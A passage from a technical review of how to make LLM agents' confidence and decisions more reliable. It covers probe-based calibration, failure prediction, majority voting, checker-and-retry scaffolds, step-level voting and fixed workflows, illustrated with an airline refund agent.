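A model can also get this result without training on hidden states. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the final confidence number directly on whether each answer was right, and in a single run it had the best AUROC on the unfamiliar sets. However, the number can contradict the reasoning. Among responses that mentioned a confidence in both the reasoning and the final number, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases for ConfTuner and 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

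Training on the probe's scores worked better than training on each question's success rate over ten samples, which is surprising because the success rate was a much closer estimate of the true rate. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score depends only on information in the model's hidden state, which the model can learn to report, while the success rate also reflects variation the model can only memorise question by question. Their evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. In a follow-up test, they reassigned the same success-rate values to follow the probe's ranking, and ECE on the unfamiliar sets fell from 0.228 to 0.145. Nearly all of the improvement in Brier score came from questions the models almost never got right.

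Xi and colleagues had first tried reinforcement learning with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, of 437 steps, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can hardly reinforce confidence values a model almost never produces. But Xi and colleagues describe these runs as lightly tuned, and other groups have cut ECE substantially with RLCR, so the failure is better evidence that such training stalls easily than that it can't achieve much.

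Yeh and colleagues express a confidence signal in words without retraining the model. They calibrate the signal, look up phrases that readers associate with that level of confidence, and have a second model rewrite the answer using those phrases. When the signal was agreement among samples, the AUROC of the wording on MMLU rose from 0.51 to 0.64. However, that signal requires several samples for each question, while Xi and colleagues' model needs only one answer.

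### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that information about correctness is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a probe trained on one dataset often does badly on another. Results from 2026 suggest that a probe's ranking of answers transfers better than its probabilities, at least between similar kinds of question.

Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on TriviaQA alone, had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about people and places, 0.83 on questions from web searches and 0.70 on SimpleQA. On MATH-500, it still ranked Qwen3-14B's answers well (0.86, against 0.64 for stated confidence), but its scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.40. The model gets 94% of those problems right, but only 73% of the questions on which the probe's scores were calibrated. An operator could use such a probe on a new subject after rescaling its scores with some graded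 answers from that subject.

Alves and Vermeersch describe their head's transfer to new datasets as modest, though the head was still the most robust of the methods they compared. Its AUROC was only 0.62 on the 164 TruthfulQA questions in their test. TruthfulQA made up about 2% of their data, so the head had seen few answers of that kind.

More complicated probes don't seem to solve the problem. *Local or Escalate?* (2026) used a linear probe to decide when a speech model should pass a query to a stronger system. The probe averaged 0.78 on external English test sets, where next-token probabilities performed close to chance. Two non-linear versions scored 0.06 to 0.07 lower. Xi and colleagues also found no consistent gain from replacing their linear probe with a small neural network.

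### Probes on agent tasks

For agents, the results look strong when attempts at different tasks are pooled, but weaker when only attempts at the same task are compared. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained probes to predict whether small models would fail in TextCraft, a crafting game, and in the WebShop simulation. In TextCraft, AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. For one model in WebShop, it rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. These figures pool attempts at different tasks.

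Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, separated comparisons between one model's attempts at the same task from comparisons across tasks or models. They mostly used programming tasks that agents had attempted repeatedly. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate a pooled AUROC involved different tasks or different models. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task, and never saw the attempt in progress, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945 but scored exactly 0.5, or chance level, within tasks.

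The monitors they tested, including hidden-state probes, scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks early in an attempt. The signal grew stronger later in the attempt and was clearer for weaker agents, which may partly explain why small models look so predictable in *Doomed from the Start*. Hathidara's ALFWorld agents, described earlier, also got better at recognising hard tasks but not detectably better at recognising bad attempts.

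Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping attempts early saves resources only if the AUROC within tasks reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. Under a fixed budget, choosing which tasks get more computation worked better than stopping attempts early. The airline could use a probe at the start to help decide which refund requests to send to staff, but the probe would be a poor basis for interrupting an agent halfway through a request.

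## How much can scaffolding add without further training?

Scaffolding can add a lot when a model's errors vary from run to run or when software can check its answers, but it adds little when the model makes the same mistake every time. Most methods call the model several times for each request, and the operator pays for those extra calls every time.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and called it self-consistency.

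Suppose the airline agent decides a refund request correctly 60% of the time, and the scaffold takes the majority of five independent decisions. The chance that at least three are correct is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

For a request that the agent gets right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. Voting makes the agent more consistent on both requests, but on the second it makes the wrong decision more likely. The effect is small when accuracy starts near 50%, with outcome consistency rising only from 0.04 to 0.13. An agent that starts at 80% accuracy reaches 94%, and its pass^5 rises from 0.33 to 0.74.

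When more than two answers are possible, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

Newer models seem to gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found small gains that levelled off early, while compute rose in proportion to the number of samples. On MATH-500, Google's Flash-Lite model improved up to about ten samples and got slightly worse beyond 15. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three agent runs roughly tripled the compute and lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points. However, that paper promotes a rival method, and three is the fewest runs that allow a vote.

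Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single answer and found that, for small models, voting lowered accuracy on most hard science problems. Neither agreement among a few samples nor token entropy predicted which problems these would be. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated that voting only where it helped would make small models 1.09 to 1.74 times as accurate as they are with five votes on every problem, with less than a third of the computation. No operator can predict perfectly where voting will help, so these figures are an upper limit.

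### Shared errors

The arithmetic above assumes independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which reports on a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, is 0.3, then eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 3.3 independent ones. Giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, which was meant to make the errors less alike, did not help.

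Agents A and B are the two extremes. Agent B's failure on a task doesn't predict whether its next attempt will fail, so ρ is 0 and voting helps. Agent A always fails the same four tasks, so ρ is 1 and voting over five attempts is no more accurate than a single attempt.

Real models can be very close to agent A. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that 30 estimates from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. A model's estimates scattered independently around its typical answer to each question, but that typical answer was inaccurate, and averaging can't correct that. Estimates from different models still had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 of them worth about 1.65 independent ones.

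A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Votes weighted by confidence

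DeepConf, a method from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), gives more weight to confident attempts when votes are counted. Two approvals with a confidence of 0.9 each would beat three denials with 0.5 each, by 1.8 to 1.5. Another version keeps only the most confident 10% of attempts for the vote.

This helps only if the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. The signals described earlier ranked the right answer above the wrong one only about 52% to 67% of the time, so large gains would be surprising. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf's measures with 128 attempts per question and found that they barely changed the result of the vote. Keeping only the most confident 10% of attempts had a larger effect but worked less well than in the original experiments, perhaps because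 it left about 13 votes instead of about 51. Even 13 attempts is probably more than an airline would run for a refund request.

### Checking and retrying

A scaffold can also check each answer and try again if the answer fails. Suppose a checker accepts every right decision and a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt then produces an accepted right decision with probability p, an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, or another try. With unlimited retries, the chance that the final decision is right is

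p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.6 and f = 0.2, this is 88%. The agent needs 1.5 attempts on average, and its pass^5 on such a request rises from 0.078 to 0.53. A majority vote over five attempts reaches only 68%.

| Right on a single attempt | Majority of five | Retrying until accepted (f = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 36% |
| 40% | 32% | 77% |
| 60% | 68% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% |

Retrying helps even when the agent is usually wrong, because the checker adds information. How much it helps depends on how well the checker discriminates between right and wrong decisions. If acceptance counts as a confidence of 1 and rejection as 0, this checker has an AUROC of 0.9. A checker that accepted right and wrong decisions equally often would have an AUROC of 0.5, and the agent would stay at 60% however often it retried. A checker that only recognises hard requests doesn't help here, because every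 attempt is at the same request.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to a limited number of attempts. If the checker accepts each attempt with probability s, the agent's success rate after N attempts is the maximum multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. In the example, s is 0.68, so the success rate is 79% with two attempts and 85% with three.

Retrying doesn't help with a task the agent never solves. Llama-3-8B solved the average problem in a mathematics test 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have found at least one right answer in ten attempts on 96% of them. It did so on only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

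The scaffold must also run the check before the decision takes effect, because an airline agent can't retry a refund it has already paid.

### Imperfect checkers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much imperfect checks limit the benefit of retrying. They let models of different strengths write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard unit tests, then used more thorough tests to see whether it was correct. The programs that passed were wrong more often when weaker models wrote them, so many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

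Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program 1 point and subtracted up to 8 points for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones. In the table above, the final decision is wrong 12% of the time if the agent's success rate is 60%, but 64% of the time if it is 10%. If a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, retrying until the checker accepts earns an average of 0.41 points on the easier request and loses 2.2 on the harder one. The airline's agent should therefore stop after a few rejections and pass the request to an employee.

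Using public data from the same and other benchmarks, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. On one benchmark, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. If, for illustration, Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solved 90%, 12% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be wrong but only 3% of GPT-4o's. The stronger model is still the better choice, but an operator who switches to it should test the checker again.

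Adding checkers has the same weakness as adding votes. Iyengar compared the majority verdict from nine calls to language-model judges with the verdict from a single call. On GPQA, the extra calls raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidate answers. On MATH-500 they made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

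A strict checker can also lower the success rate when there is no second attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, rejecting every patch the checker scored below 0.5 cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because many of the rejected patches were correct. But Iyengar counts every rejection as a failure, and an operator who can send rejected patches to a programmer might still prefer the strict checker.

The best combination of attempts, models and checks varied so much that every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case. Choosing the combination by testing on a small set of tasks with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight.

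### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99^100), if errors are independent and any one error ruins the task. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses a tax task with five required steps to explain why real results differ. If each step is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 59% of cases right. But the agent would get 90% right if all the errors fell on the same difficult cases, and only 50% if no two errors fell on the same case.

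Khanal and colleagues measured how success falls in practice as tasks get longer. The ten models they tested completed an average of 76.3% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes, but 52.1% of those that take over two hours. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls, so human time is a poor guide to the number of steps.

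Khanal and colleagues' figures give only mixed support to their conclusion that success falls faster as tasks get longer than independent errors would predict. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as equivalent to about four short ones, so if errors were independent, its success rate would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Only two of the ten models did worse than that.

They also report that, for the four best models, the variance in success was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and they regard this as a sign of capability. Most of the increase follows from the success rates alone. MiniMax M2.5's success rate p fell from 94% to 83%, which by itself makes p(1 − p) about 2.4 times as large, close to the 2.6 they measured.

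Khanal and colleagues compared ReAct, a basic loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, with a scaffold that added a notepad for the model's observations. On tasks longer than half an hour, six models did worse with the notepad, and it made little difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes uses up steps, and the growing notepad takes up space in every later prompt.

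They recommend breaking long tasks into short ones and estimate that this would add 13 points to DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks. They did not test this, and their calculation assumes that a whole task would succeed as often as one short piece. DeepSeek V3 succeeds on 92.9% of short tasks, so it would complete four in a row only 74% of the time, less than the 79.8% it already achieves on the longest tasks. Splitting a task helps more if something corrects errors between pieces. With the checker from the earlier example and unlimited retries, each piece would succeed 98.5% of the time, and all four would succeed 94% of the time.

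### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors after every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

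A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini chose each move. The prompt contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The scaffold kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each step is 99% accurate and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the chance of an error at each step falls to about one in a million. The 100-step task would then succeed 99.99% of the time instead of 37%, using about three times as many calls. A million-step task would still succeed only about one time in three, but a lead of four votes would raise that to 99%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

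GPT-4.1 mini usually made an error on roughly one move in 1,000, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes. They also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. These responses were more often wrong, and discarding them left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using at least three million calls. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

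Few real tasks suit scaffolding this well. The prompt supplied the strategy, the current position contained everything the model needed to know about earlier moves, and software could compare answers exactly. Errors were also rare and mostly differed between samples. Meyerson and colleagues accept that they tested how well a model carries out a plan, not whether it can devise one.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried voting at each step of another puzzle, in which two equal rows of pieces swap places. GPT-5.2 solved it every time with 14 pieces a side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16, even though that version takes the most moves. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time, so adding votes still produced the wrong answer on those moves.

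Their remedy, also called LEAD, looks further ahead when the first samples disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the scaffold then takes a vote on the move in question. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. LEAD solved all three versions every time. But if all the first samples agree on a wrong move, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead.

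### Fixed workflows

A developer can fix the order of the steps in ordinary code and call the model only inside individual steps. The airline's code might look up the booking, have the model classify the customer's reason, apply the fare rules and issue the payment, so the model cannot skip the policy.

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had experts write such a workflow. Their system passed 35.56% of tests, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, an earlier system that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the gain may come from the experts' knowledge of the task.

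*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) measured how closely repeated runs matched. Two small open models each calculated credit losses on 12 loans and classified ten contract clauses, 100 times per task. Without a fixed workflow, between 42% and 91% of runs exactly matched the most common record of plan, actions and output. Fixing the order of steps and the tool for each raised this share in one of the four combinations of model and task, but lowered it in two. The models still wrote the plan in their own words, and any difference in wording, even between "load_document" and "Load Document", counted as a mismatch.

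Requiring the plan in a fixed format raised the share to between 98% and 100%. Much of this improvement came from how the plans were recorded, because the software logged a standard version of the plan instead of the model's wording. The models already succeeded on at least 97% of runs without the workflow, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether workflows make outcomes more consistent. The full workflow used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent. It made one model 14% to 25% faster but the other 41% to 47% slower.

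A fixed workflow handles only the cases its developers planned for. If they didn't plan for a customer who would accept a later flight instead of a refund, either they have to add another branch to the code or an employee has to handle the request.

### Handing over doubtful cases

A confidence threshold raises accuracy on automated answers but reduces how many answers are automated. With the cut-off described earlier, Alves and Vermeersch's confidence head would raise that accuracy from 82% to 95%, but it would send about 34 of every 100 answers to staff, and about 20 of those were already right.

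The scaffold can also use agreement as the threshold. Suppose the airline runs each request five times and automates the decision only if at least four runs agree. A request that the agent gets right 60% of the time would go to staff in 58% of cases. The agent would decide correctly in 34% and wrongly in 9%. If staff always decide correctly, the customer gets the right decision 91% of the time, and pass^5 rises from 0.078 to 0.63. A request that the agent gets right 90% of the time would rarely reach staff. But the threshold wouldn't catch errors that the agent repeats every time.

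### Compared with training

The scaffolding experiments above left the models' weights fixed, and comparing their gains with those from training in other studies would mix different models and tasks. We can roughly estimate the trade-off using the earlier example of ten requests, where the agent is right 70% of the time on seven of them and 40% of the time on the other three. The last column assumes that training the agent on its own majority decisions makes it give those decisions every time.

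| | One attempt | Majority of five | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 68% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Model calls per request | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Voting over five runs gives most of the gain in accuracy but much less of the gain in repeated success. Training costs more up front but less per request, so it suits an airline that gets many similar requests. Voting also preserves the disagreement between runs, which this kind of training removes, so the scaffold can still use it to send doubtful requests to staff.

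Neither method corrects the agent's answers to the three requests it usually gets wrong. That takes information from outside the model, such as an answer key during training or a reliable checker when the customer makes the request.
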